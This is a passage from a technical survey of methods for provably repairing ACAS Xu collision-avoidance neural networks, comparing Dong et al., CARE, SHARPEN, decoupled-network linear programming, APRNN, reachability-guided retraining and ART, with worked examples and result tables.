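The method may change at most 15 of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network, and each of them at most 50 times. Because the boxes are small, the counterexamples in a box tend to be similar, so the method uses only one at a time. If correcting one does not correct the rest, DeepPoly cannot prove the property and the search continues.

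The result is a collection of networks and a gate that sends each input to the right one. For an ACAS Xu task, the collection is between 2 and 20 times as large as the original network, although the copies differ only in a few constants and could share the rest. The scores can jump where an input crosses from one box into another, which cannot happen in a single ReLU network.

Dong and colleagues report a success rate of 98.46% on the 36 ACAS Xu tasks. This figure is the average share of boxes repaired. Counting only the tasks in which the method repaired every box gives 32 out of 36, or 89%:

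| Property | Tasks | Fully repaired | Partly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | 34 | 31 | N(3,9): 19 of 20 boxes; N(4,6): 9 of 10; N(4,8): 7 of 9 |
| φ7 | 1 | 0 | N(1,9): 9 of 11 boxes |
| φ8 | 1 | 1 | None |

On average, the method changed about three units for each box, or 1% of the hidden units. The φ8 repair took 2.98 minutes, less than a third of the time for the partial repair of φ7. Dong and colleagues also tried ten step sizes between 0.05 and 0.5 in place of 0.35, but none repaired more than nine of the 11 boxes for φ7. For φ8, every step size of 0.3 or more repaired all 11 boxes, while the smallest repaired only seven.

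For the 32 completed tasks, the gated collection provably satisfies the property throughout its region, which is a much stronger result than correcting a list of points. But the failure on φ7 matters because φ7 restricts the advisory itself.

### Ranking units by intervention

CARE, introduced in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), looks for responsible units by estimating each hidden unit's effect on the unwanted behaviour. It holds the unit's output at a fixed value, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages a measure of that behaviour, which for safety properties is the score of the desired output. It then ranks the units by their effect and selects the top 10%, about 30 units in an ACAS Xu network.

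The gradient in Dong and colleagues' method describes the effect of a very small change in a unit's output at one counterexample, while CARE measures the effect of a larger change, averaged over many inputs. Sun and colleagues argue that an intervention identifies a cause and a gradient reflects only correlation. This seems overstated, since a gradient also describes what would happen if the unit's output changed.

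CARE then adjusts the weights of the selected units with particle swarm optimisation. It keeps 20 candidate sets of weights, called particles. In each round, every particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best position it has found so far, and partly towards the best position that any particle has found. The best position is the one with the lowest value of

(1 − α) · (violation rate) + α · (1 − accuracy),

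where the violation rate is the share of sampled inputs that break the property and α sets the balance between the two aims. The search ends when a candidate passes the property check, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds. It needs no gradients, and it can change weights in several layers at once.

The ACAS Xu tests covered N(2,9) with φ8, N(1,9) with φ7 and N(3,3) with φ2. For each network, Sun and colleagues sampled 10,000 counterexamples and 10,000 inputs that the network handled correctly. After repair, fewer than 1% of the counterexamples still violated the property, and the networks did no worse on the other inputs. CARE removed slightly more violations on average than PRDNN, which repairs decoupled networks by linear programming.

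These figures do not show that any of the three properties holds. CARE counts a network as free of violations once the violation rate is below a chosen threshold, and at a rate just under 1%, almost 100 of the 10,000 sampled counterexamples would still fail. Even a rate of zero would not prove that a property holds. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen counterexamples still failed, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the old counterexamples still fail, and a verifier would have to rule out those remaining failures.

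The result for N(3,3) raises a further doubt, because this network probably satisfies the original φ2. It is absent from Dong and colleagues' list, and Boetius and colleagues also found that 34 networks break φ2, leaving exactly one exception besides N(4,2), which could be N(3,3). If N(3,3) does satisfy the original φ2, nobody could have sampled 10,000 counterexamples to that property from it. Sun and colleagues may have used a stricter version, as Ma and colleagues later did. The results for φ7 and φ8 do not have this problem.

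*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which estimates how much each layer and unit contributes to an error and then searches for better weights without using gradients. It was tested on image classifiers with hidden backdoors or a weakness to adversarial inputs, and on networks that discriminate between groups of people, but not on ACAS Xu. SHARPEN repaired one large image network in about 181 seconds, while CARE took more than 39,000. In the backdoor tests, SHARPEN locates the fault by comparing the faulty network with a clean version of it. The public ACAS Xu networks have no clean version, so this procedure would need to change to work on them. SHARPEN is also designed to achieve a low violation rate rather than to prove that the repaired network satisfies its properties.

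### Solving for weights that work throughout a region

The methods above either correct only a finite list of inputs or call a verifier after each edit. Another approach is to solve directly for weights that satisfy the property at every input in the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), motivated by ACAS Xu, worked on this problem in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*. They express the search for a small weight change that works over an infinite set of inputs as a problem for a solver that combines logic with arithmetic.

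Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, explain why direct repair is so hard. Verification means determining whether a counterexample x exists for fixed weights, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Direct repair means determining whether there are weights w such that the output is permitted for all x in the region. Adding the choice of weights moves the problem into the class Σ₂, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP.

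To keep the problem manageable, Cohen and Stricman let only a few weights vary and hold the rest at their original values. They also add optional constraints that favor agreement with the original network, for example at selected training points. Their approach can produce a network that provably meets its specification, but only if the network is very small. The networks in their main experiments had 22 or 162 parameters, and an ACAS Xu network has about 80 times as many parameters as the larger ones.

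## Repairing every input in a region by linear programming

Solving for weights that satisfy a property throughout a region is hard mainly because changing a hidden layer can switch ReLU units on or off. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this problem by repairing a slightly different kind of network, in which new weights never switch a unit. The search for a repair then becomes a linear program, even when the property covers infinitely many inputs. In 2023 Thakur and three other researchers published a method that also uses linear programming but produces an ordinary network. Both methods have been tested on N(2,9), the network that violates φ2 and φ8.

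### Two copies of the weights

A weight in a ReLU network does two jobs. It affects which inputs make a unit active, and it affects how much the unit outputs when it is active. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network that has one input, x. For positive x, its output is

f(x) = −A + B, where A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 1).

(Another hidden unit is active only for negative x, so it does not affect the output here.) The output falls from 0 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1 and then stays at −1. The two linear regions meet at x = 1, where unit B becomes active.

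Suppose that the weight on x in unit B changes from 1 to 2, so that B = ReLU(2x − 1). While B is active, the output now rises with x instead of staying flat. But B also becomes active at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. At x = 0.7, for example, B outputs 0 until the weight reaches about 1.43 and then grows steadily, so the network's output is not a linear function of the weight.

A decoupled network keeps two copies of the weights, one for each job. It processes an input in two steps:

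1. The activation channel, which uses one copy, runs exactly like the original network. Its only purpose is to determine which units are active.
2. The value channel, which uses the other copy, computes the output. Each unit calculates its weighted sum but does not apply ReLU. If the matching unit in the activation channel is active, the unit passes on its sum unchanged, even if the sum is negative. Otherwise it outputs zero.

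Before the repair, both copies equal the original weights, so the decoupled network has the same outputs as the original. The repair changes only the value channel.

### Why repairing one layer is a linear program

For a given input, the activation channel settles in advance which units pass on their values. Everything that remains is multiplication by weights and addition. In a network with three layers of weights and no biases, the output is

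y = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x,

where each W is a matrix of value weights, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. If the repair adds a matrix of changes, Δ, to W₂ and leaves the other layers alone, the output becomes

y + W₃ D₂ Δ D₁ W₁ x.

Δ appears only once, so the output is a linear function of the changes. If the repair also changed W₁, the output would contain products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle. The method therefore repairs one layer at a time.

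Goldberger and colleagues' two-unit network illustrates a benefit and a drawback of decoupling. For the input (3, 4), unit 1 was inactive and unit 2 output 2. The repair had to make unit 1's output at least as large as unit 2's, a requirement no linear program could describe. In a decoupled network, unit 1 stays inactive for this input however the value weights change, so the requirement becomes one linear inequality, 3a + 4b ≤ −2, where a and b are the changes to unit 2's weights. A linear program can solve this easily, but the edit that worked by making unit 1 active is no longer available.

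If the linear program has a solution, solving it gives the smallest change to the chosen layer's value weights, measured in the L1 or L∞ norm, that meets the requirements. If it has no solution, no change to those weights can meet them. Gradient descent cannot prove that no such change exists, because a failed run might have succeeded with other settings. The lack of a solution does not rule out a repair in another layer, or one that also moves the boundaries between linear regions.

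### From infinitely many inputs to a list of corners

A linear program needs a finite list of inequalities, so the method has to reduce a region of inputs to a finite list of points. Decoupling makes this possible because the repair never changes the activation channel. The linear regions therefore stay where they were, and the repaired network is still a single linear function inside each one.

Every point in a linear region is a weighted average of the region's corners. Because the network is linear in the region, its output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. If the outputs at all the corners satisfy a linear inequality, every weighted average of them does too. Checking the corners is therefore enough, provided that the property consists of linear inequalities that must all hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points.

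In their one-input example, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network breaks this for every x above 0.8. The interval covers parts of two linear regions, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. This gives four key points, because x = 1 is a corner of both. Let a be the change to the weight in unit A, and let b and c be the changes to the weight and the bias in unit B:

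| Key point | Active units | Output before | Output after the changes | Output if a = −0.2 and b = c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5a | −0.4 |
| 1, from the left | A | −1 | −1 − a | −0.8 |
| 1, from the right | A and B | −1 | −1 − a + b + c | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | A and B | −1 | −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c | −0.7 |

At x = 0.5, the output stays at or below −0.4 only if a is at least −0.2. At x = 1, approached from the left, the output reaches −0.8 only if a is at most −0.2. So a must be −0.2. The other two key points need no other change, and the smallest repair lowers a single weight from 1 to 0.8. Checking these four points proves the property for every input in the interval.

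The method has to check x = 1 twice because a decoupled network's output can jump there. For example, another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs to the same network requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest change that meets both requirements adds 0.6 to the weight in unit A and about 1.13 to the weight in unit B. The output at x = 1 is then −1.6 when approached from the left and about −0.47 from the right, because unit B still switches on at x = 1 but no longer starts from zero.

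An ordinary ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump like this, so the repaired network is in general no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Software that runs or verifies ordinary ReLU networks would need changes to handle it. The decoupled network is also slower. In a later test with a digit classifier, it took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original.

The one exception is a repair that changes only the output layer. No ReLU unit follows the change, and the hidden layers of the two channels remain identical, so one can copy the new output weights into the original network and discard the second channel. The repair of N(2,9) changed only the output layer.

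### Ten slices through φ8

φ8 permits only two advisories, COC and weak left. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not apply their method to it directly, for two reasons.

The available software for listing linear regions worked only in two dimensions on a network the size of an ACAS Xu network, partly because the number of regions grows so quickly with dimension. Theoretical work suggests that a network with m hidden units has on the order of mⁿ linear regions in an n-dimensional set of inputs. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, this gives about 90,000 regions in two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion in five, though these are only rough estimates.

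Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations of φ8. For example, the distance and the intruder's speed might vary within a slice while the two angles and the ownship's speed stay fixed.

The other reason is the "or" in φ8, which a linear program cannot express. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a stricter requirement. At each key point, they checked which of COC and weak left the original network preferred, and required that advisory. (They describe this as choosing the "higher" of the two. The lowest score wins in the public networks, so they presumably mean the higher-ranked advisory.)

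This step may leave a gap in the proof. The argument about corners works only if every corner of a linear region has the same requirement. If the boundary between COC and weak left runs through a linear region, some corners require COC and others require weak left. An input between them could then get a forbidden advisory, as in the earlier example for φ8, where the output halfway between two permitted outputs was forbidden. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that any network satisfying their stricter property also satisfies φ8, but they do not explain how they treated such regions. Cutting each of these regions along the boundary would close the gap.

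The ten slices produced more than 150,000 key points. Each needed at least three inequalities, so the linear program had at least 450,000 inequalities but only 255 unknowns (the output layer's 250 weights and five biases). The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7.0 seconds for the solver and 1.5 seconds to find the linear regions.

Only the output layer could be repaired, because the linear program had no solution for any other layer. This contrasts with Dong and colleagues' argument that the output layer is often too late in the network for a repair. The result may be partly due to the method, which freezes the activation patterns and fixes one advisory at each key point. The best layer to repair also varies from task to task. When Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected 400 photographs in an image classifier, drawdown was 5.1% for the best layer and 51.4% for the worst.

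### Comparison with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their repair with two kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples. One adjusted all the weights and was meant to run until the network got every example right. The other adjusted a single layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the examples.

Two sets of 5,466 inputs, separate from those used for the repair, served as tests. One contained counterexamples to φ8 from 12 other random slices. The other contained inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The results were as follows:

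| | Linear programming | Fine-tuning, all layers | Fine-tuning, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 21.2 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes | Under 3 seconds |
| Errors on the examples used for fine-tuning (3 before) | 0 | 181 | 10 to 50 |
| New counterexamples corrected | 5,176 (94.7%) | 5,250 (96.0%) | 100% for either of the last two layers, under 10% for the others |
| Correct inputs that became wrong | 0 | 650 (11.9%) | Under 1% |

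Fine-tuning all the layers corrected slightly more of the new counterexamples, but it broke nearly an eighth of the inputs that had been correct and never satisfied its own examples. Fine-tuning only one of the last two layers corrected every new counterexample, more than the linear program did, with a drawdown of less than 1%. But the linear program had no measured drawdown, and it comes with a proof for the slices.

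The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage in one respect, because both versions of fine-tuning had very few examples of the fault to learn from. The examples were random points from the ten slices, as many as there were key points, and the original network got only three of them wrong. Anyone repairing the network by retraining would first collect many counterexamples.

### What the slices leave open

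The ten slices have no volume in the five-dimensional input space, so the chance that a real encounter falls exactly on one of them is zero. The proof therefore does not show that the repaired network satisfies φ8 across the full five-dimensional region. In testing, the network still violated φ8, giving a forbidden advisory for 290 of the 5,466 new counterexamples.

The drawdown test also probably covers only the narrow set of encounters that φ8 describes, because Sotoudeh and Thakur sampled the correct inputs in a similar way to the counterexamples. But the repair could have changed advisories anywhere, since every score that N(2,9) produces depends on its output layer. And if an input counts as correct whenever φ8 permits its advisory, a switch from weak left to COC would not have counted as drawdown.

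A proof for a low-dimensional set is more useful when the property is also low-dimensional. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur paired images of handwritten digits with the same images covered in fog, and required the network to label every image on the straight line between each pair correctly. Each line represents increasing amounts of fog, so the proof covers exactly the inputs of interest. ACAS Xu properties allow all five inputs to vary, or at least four of them to vary widely, so slices cover only a sample of the inputs to which each property applies.

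Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their result with that of Goldberger and colleagues, who corrected only three points in several days. Sotoudeh and Thakur say both teams used the same ACAS Xu network, which supports the guess that Goldberger and colleagues had been working on N(2,9). Sotoudeh and Thakur's method is faster at correcting a list of inputs, but Goldberger and colleagues spent those days running a verifier to try to prove the property in all five dimensions, which the experiment with slices did not attempt.

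### Moving a whole box into one linear region

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that can repair five-dimensional regions without listing the linear regions inside them. APRNN takes a box, or another convex shape with a known list of corners, and changes the network's weights until the whole shape lies inside a single linear region. The network is then one linear function on the shape, so checking the corners is enough.

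Their one-input example shows why this step is necessary. For positive x, the network's output is

g(x) = ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5,

and it must lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. (The full example also has a requirement for negative inputs, which affects the size of the changes.) The table compares a repair that considers only the two ends of the interval with APRNN's repair:

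| | Output at x = 1.5 | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair of the two ends only | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| APRNN after its first stage | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| APRNN after its second stage | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The repair of the two ends fails because the graph still has a peak at x = 2, where the unit ReLU(x − 2) becomes active. APRNN's first stage removes the peak from the interval by changing this unit to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which becomes active only at x = 3. The graph is now a straight line from 1.5 to 3, although the output at x = 3 is still too high. The second stage changes the weights and bias of the output layer to bring both ends within the limits. Because the graph between them remains a straight line, every output there is within the limits too.

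For a larger network and many shapes, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each shape, choose a reference point and record which units are active there.
2. For every corner of the shape and every unit, add an inequality that keeps the unit's weighted sum on the same side of zero as at the reference point.
3. Solve these inequalities in stages, starting with the first hidden layers and moving towards the output. After each stage, every shape lies within one linear region of the layers treated so far.
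4. In the final stage, add the property's inequalities at every corner and solve for the last set of changes.

If the activation pattern is the same at every corner, it is the same throughout the shape. In the first hidden layer, a unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the input, so if it is positive at every corner, it is positive everywhere between them. The layer's outputs are then linear functions of the input, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

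Each stage is a linear program because it changes the weights of only one layer. It may also change the biases of that layer and later ones, since biases are added and changing them doesn't multiply unknowns together. The solver minimises a combination of how much the weights and biases change and how much the outputs at the corners change. Over several stages, the method can change every layer, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method changes only one.

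The repaired network has the same structure and size as the original, so any verifier for ReLU networks can check it. It also takes no longer to run, unlike a network patched by Fu and Li's method.

### APRNN on N(2,9)

Tao and colleagues repaired N(2,9) twice. Both times, they required the network to satisfy five properties at once: φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8.

Their smaller experiment dealt with selected boxes. They cut the properties' regions into five-dimensional boxes and picked 24 that contained violations. Throughout each box, the repaired network had to satisfy the properties and always give the same advisory. The repair involved six stages for the hidden layers and one for the output layer. For comparison, they also ran PRDNN, the tool that implements Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. It cannot handle five-dimensional boxes, so they gave it 1,368 points sampled from the 24 boxes:

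| | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to repair | 24 whole boxes | 1,368 points |
| Time | 56 seconds | 848 seconds |
| Other counterexamples corrected (of 169,625) | 100% | 92.58% |
| New violations (of 283,772,487 inputs with none before) | 0.60% | 0.45% |

PRDNN's network still broke the requirements at other points in the boxes, the usual risk of pointwise repair. Its running time is surprising, since Sotoudeh and Thakur's program handled more than 150,000 key points in 21.2 seconds. But Tao and colleagues used their own implementation and also required a single advisory in each box, so the two times are not directly comparable.

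The 0.60% rate in the last row of the table means about 1.7 million new violations, ten times the number of other counterexamples that APRNN corrected. Whether the network became worse overall depends on how Tao and colleagues sampled the two sets. If both came from the same grid of inputs, violations outside the 24 boxes rose from 0.06% of the grid before the repair to about 0.6% after it. When violations are this rare, a repair can have a low drawdown and still create more violations than it removes.

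Tao and colleagues' larger experiment avoids this problem by covering the regions of all five properties in full. They cut these regions into 230 boxes and each box into 120 simplices, for a total of 27,600 simplices. A simplex is the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and in five dimensions it has six corners, compared with 32 for a box. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds, using four stages for the hidden layers and one for the output layer. The result is a single ordinary network that provably satisfies all five properties.

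This result is much stronger than the one for slices. It covers the original five-dimensional properties and handles φ2 and φ8 in one network, while Dong and colleagues treated them as separate tasks and needed a collection of networks for each. However, Tao and colleagues do not report drawdown for this experiment. The proof rules out new violations of the five properties, but it does not show how many advisories changed within their regions or how the network behaves elsewhere.

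### Why large boxes have to be split

φ8's region covers a wide range of distances and speeds, and N(2,9) has a great many linear regions there. To give the whole region one activation pattern, APRNN would have to move the switching boundary of every unit out of it. Each score would then be a single linear function of the five inputs for all these encounters, which is a drastic simplification of what the network learned from the table.

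Splitting the region allows a different pattern in each piece. Tao and colleagues give the box size in their larger experiment as 0.13. If this is a fraction of each input's full range, φ8's region would need 160 boxes, with eight intervals for the distance, one for each angle, five for the ownship's speed and four for the intruder's speed. φ2's region would need 64. Together these would make up 224 of the 230 boxes, which suggests that this reading is correct. The boxes would still be quite large, with each box for φ8 covering about 7,600 feet of distance, 120 feet per second of ownship speed and 150 feet per second of intruder speed.

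Splitting gives only limited freedom because neighbouring pieces share corners. If a unit must be active throughout one simplex and inactive throughout the next, its weighted sum must be zero or more at every corner of the first and zero or less at every corner of the second, so it must be exactly zero at every corner they share. A trained unit will hardly ever meet this condition by chance. The linear program therefore has to move the unit's switching boundary onto the faces between the pieces, push it out of the region, or make the unit output zero throughout.

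All three options probably leave the network with fewer and simpler linear regions. The objective limits the damage by penalising changes to the outputs at the corners, but not inside a piece, where the original network may have had many bends. The missing drawdown figure for the larger experiment is therefore a serious gap. Comparing the original and repaired networks' advisories at random points inside the simplices would show how much detail the repair removed.

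The number of corners also limits the method, because it doubles with each added dimension, from 32 for a five-dimensional box to 65,536 for a sixteen-dimensional one. In a test on a digit classifier, APRNN took 13,193 seconds to repair a sixteen-dimensional box. ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because it has only five inputs, and its difficulty comes from the number of pieces.

### When the linear program has no solution

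Even a simple requirement can be impossible to meet within one linear region. Tao and colleagues give an example with one input, in which the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3, and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. If all three points lie in the same linear region, the output at x = 3 is the average of the outputs at the other two, so it can be at most 0.45 and the linear program has no solution. A network with a bend between the points can meet the requirement, and APRNN finds a repair if the user chooses reference points that place the inputs in different linear regions.

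An infeasible linear program is therefore less conclusive for APRNN than for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. It rules out a repair only for the chosen reference points, pieces and stages, and a different choice might succeed. The early stages can also cause a later stage to fail, because they fix most of the network before the property's own inequalities apply.

APRNN's requirements must be inequalities that all hold together. φ2 and φ8 allow alternatives, so the repair must use one alternative for each piece of the region. If neighbouring pieces of φ8's region require different advisories, say COC in one and weak left in the next, the scores of those two advisories must be equal at every corner the pieces share. Enough of these equalities can make the linear program infeasible.

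How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. When Ma and colleagues tested APRNN on their stricter version of φ2, it repaired only 8 of the 36 networks and failed on N(2,9), which Tao and colleagues had repaired successfully. The results are compatible because Ma and colleagues required COC throughout the region and divided it differently, into just over 500 pieces. Still, one successful repair of N(2,9) is weak evidence of how the method will perform on the other networks.

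## Retraining guided by reachable sets

APRNN calculates its repair directly, but it must first force each piece of a property's region into one linear region. Retraining by gradient descent does not require this, so all the weights can change together and units can switch on or off. The user also does not have to choose between the alternatives in φ7 or φ8 beforehand. However, it is hard to find a loss that reflects the whole region instead of a few sampled counterexamples.

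Two methods derive such a loss from the set of outputs a network can produce. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) computes this set exactly. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) computes bounds that contain the set but may be much wider. Both have produced ordinary ReLU networks that provably satisfy φ7 and φ8.

### What a reachable set contains

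A network's reachable set for an input region is the set of all outputs the network produces from inputs in that region. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) defines a network as safe if this set lies within a specified safe region. The reachable set describes only the network's outputs, not the path of an aircraft that follows its advice.

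The one-input network used earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1), has a reachable set from 0 to 1 for inputs between 0 and 2. If the output must not exceed 0.8, the part of the set above 0.8 is unsafe. Working through the two linear regions separately shows which inputs are responsible:

| Linear region | Output | Reachable outputs | Inputs with an output above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 to 1 | Above 0.8, up to 1 |
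| x from 1 to 2 | 2 − x | 0 to 1 | From 1, up to 1.2 |

A verifier might return only x = 1. The exact analysis finds the whole faulty interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

For an ACAS Xu network, the algorithm starts with the five-dimensional box that the property covers and moves it through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by the weights and adding the biases turns one convex set into another. The algorithm then applies ReLU one unit at a time. If a unit's weighted sum is positive throughout the set, nothing changes. If it is negative throughout, the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero. If its sign varies across the set, the algorithm splits the set where the sum is zero and treats each part separately.

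After the last layer, the original box has become a collection of convex sets, each from a different linear region. The algorithm takes the part of each set that the property forbids and traces it back to the inputs that produce it. These inputs also form a convex set because the network is linear there. The corners of the unsafe input set map to the corners of the unsafe output set.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program also used corners of linear regions, but it worked only on two-dimensional slices and needed the corners of every region in the slice. Yang and colleagues work in all five dimensions and need only the corners of the faulty parts.

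### From unsafe corners to new weights

The repair alternates between exact analysis and training:

1. Compute the unsafe inputs and outputs for every property that the network has to satisfy. If there are none, the properties hold and the repair is finished.
2. List the corners of all the unsafe sets.
3. For the output at each corner, find the nearest permitted output and use it as a target.
4. Train the network on these inputs and targets for 200 epochs (passes through the examples).
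5. Return to the first step, for up to 100 rounds.

The loss is

L_repair(θ) = Σ ‖N_θ(x) − ŷ‖,

where θ stands for the weights and biases, N_θ(x) is the network's output at a corner x, and ŷ is the target for that corner. The sum runs over all the corners for all the properties, and the experiments measure distance in the Euclidean norm. If y is the original output and Δy is the shortest step from y to the boundary of the forbidden set, the target is

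ŷ = y + (1 + ε) Δy.

The small positive number ε moves the target just past the boundary.

Suppose a corner for φ2 has the scores from the earlier example, with COC highest at 0.90, strong right next at 0.80 and weak left lowest at 0.50. The nearest point on the boundary has both COC and strong right at 0.85. Moving both scores by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for moving COC alone. This target keeps weak left as the advisory. Yang and colleagues saw the effect of this rule in N(2,1), where strong right usually had the second-highest score in a violation. After the repair, the range of scores changed more visibly for strong right than for weak right.

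The same rule handles the "or" in φ8. If N(2,9) gives COC 0.60, weak left 0.52 and strong left 0.50, with the other two advisories higher, the nearest boundary point has weak left and strong left at 0.51, so the target favours weak left. In the next round, the method chooses again from the network's new scores, so an early choice does not determine later ones.

One round may not be enough because training also moves the boundaries between linear regions. In the one-input example, changing the bias corrected the output at x = 1 but moved the peak to x = 0.9 and left other inputs unsafe. The next analysis would find those inputs and add the new peak to the training examples. The process is not guaranteed to remove every violation within 100 rounds, or at all.

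Yang and colleagues use all the corners because, being spread across the unsafe set, they give more information about its shape than a single worst point. They also state that the corners always include the worst violation, which is not always true for φ2. Suppose that COC scores 0.90 at two corners, tied with strong right at one and with weak left at the other, and all the remaining scores are 0.50. Both corners lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, so they add nothing to the loss. Halfway between them, weak left and strong right both score 0.70, so COC is highest by 0.20. The loss can therefore underestimate a violation. This does not affect the proof, because the next exact analysis would still find the unsafe inputs.

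### Repair without the original training data

The basic method needs only the network and its properties, so it suits ACAS Xu, whose original data are not public. The exact analysis supplies the training inputs, and the nearest permitted outputs serve as labels. But the loss has no term that preserves the network's behaviour on other inputs. Yang and colleagues therefore use a small learning rate of 0.001, which limits how far each training step moves the weights.

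Their second version, called minimal repair, adds a penalty for departing from known outputs:

minimise α · L_repair(θ) + β · L_data(θ), with α + β = 1,

where

L_data(θ) = Σ ‖N_θ(x) − t‖

and the sum covers training inputs x with known outputs t. For ACAS Xu, Yang and colleagues draw 10,000 inputs uniformly from the full range and take t from the original network. They define minimal repair as the smallest change in the weights, but this penalty measures changes in the outputs instead. That is arguably the better target, given Majd and colleagues' point that a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the outputs.

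If the ranges listed for φ7 are the full input ranges, φ2's region covers about 1/5,000 of the input space, so only about two of the 10,000 uniform samples would fall inside it. The penalty will therefore hardly interfere with the repair of φ2, even though the sample labels come from the original network and include its errors. It will also do little to protect the correct advice inside that region.

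Minimal repair requires more tuning than the basic method. Yang and colleagues tried two learning rates and three pairs of α and β for each network and kept the best of the six results, whereas the basic method used one setting for every network. Both methods repaired every network. The penalty raised average agreement with the original networks by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the small corrections at the corners seem to have done little damage even without it.

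### Training on bounds

ART avoids listing linear regions. It covers a property's region with boxes and computes lower and upper bounds on the outputs for each one. The simplest way is to compute the bounds for each unit separately. Applied to the one-input network, this gives the following results:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Upper bound on the output | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
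| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The upper bound for the whole interval combines the first unit's value at x = 2 with the second unit's value at x ≤ 1, but no single input produces both. Smaller boxes rule out more of these impossible combinations, so ART splits boxes where the bounds are loose.

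The loss for a box is the largest distance from any output within the bounds to the nearest permitted output. For a property with an "or", ART takes the smallest of the distances to the alternatives. A loss of zero in every box proves that the network satisfies the property, because the bounds contain every output the network can produce.

A positive loss is harder to interpret because the bound can overestimate the network's output. The original one-input network exceeds its limit of 0.8 by at most 0.2, but the bound of 2 for the undivided interval gives an excess of 1.2. Changing the second unit's bias to −0.8 repairs the network completely, but the bound for the undivided interval is still 2. Training on that bound would keep changing a network that already satisfies its property. With exact sets, the loss would be zero and training would stop.

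Lin and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which a network decides whether to report or ignore an object near a car. The score for "report" must be higher than that for "ignore". Simple bounds on the undivided region allow "ignore" to lead by as much as 11.875. Halving the region along both inputs lowers the largest bound to 9.125. The true maximum lead is 6.375, at the highest speed and the smallest angle. ART reached a loss of zero after 11 rounds of training, having split the region into 76 boxes.

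For ACAS Xu, ART uses the tighter bounds from DeepPoly, the verifier in Dong and colleagues' method. It first splits the properties' regions into up to 5,000 boxes. In each of up to 100 epochs, it updates the weights to reduce the sum of the property loss and an ordinary classification loss, and halves up to 200 of the boxes with the largest property loss. It cuts each of these boxes along the input that it estimates contributes most to the loss, based on the gradient and the box's width.

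Like minimal repair, ART needs data to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs and labelled them with the original networks. With splitting, ART produced provably correct versions of all 36 networks they classed as unsafe, compared with 34 without it. They also trained the nine networks they classed as safe. Without splitting, ART certified only eight of those nine, which illustrates how loose bounds can cause a failure even when the starting network has no known fault. Splitting raised the average training time only from about 58 seconds to 69.

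Lin and colleagues also tried training on individual points for eight networks that together covered all ten properties. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the properties' regions, and another used counterexamples from a verifier. Both also used the original samples and failed to make the properties hold in most cases. Lin and colleagues stopped the runs with counterexamples after 20 epochs, when they saw no further improvement.

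ART succeeded on ACAS Xu, but its training does not always reach a loss of zero. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, point out that such training may not converge, in which case it provides no guarantee. In Lin and colleagues' own experiment on predicting vehicle collisions, ART increased the number of properties satisfied from 328 to 481 out of 500, but training then stalled and left 19 unproved.

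### Results on the same ACAS Xu networks

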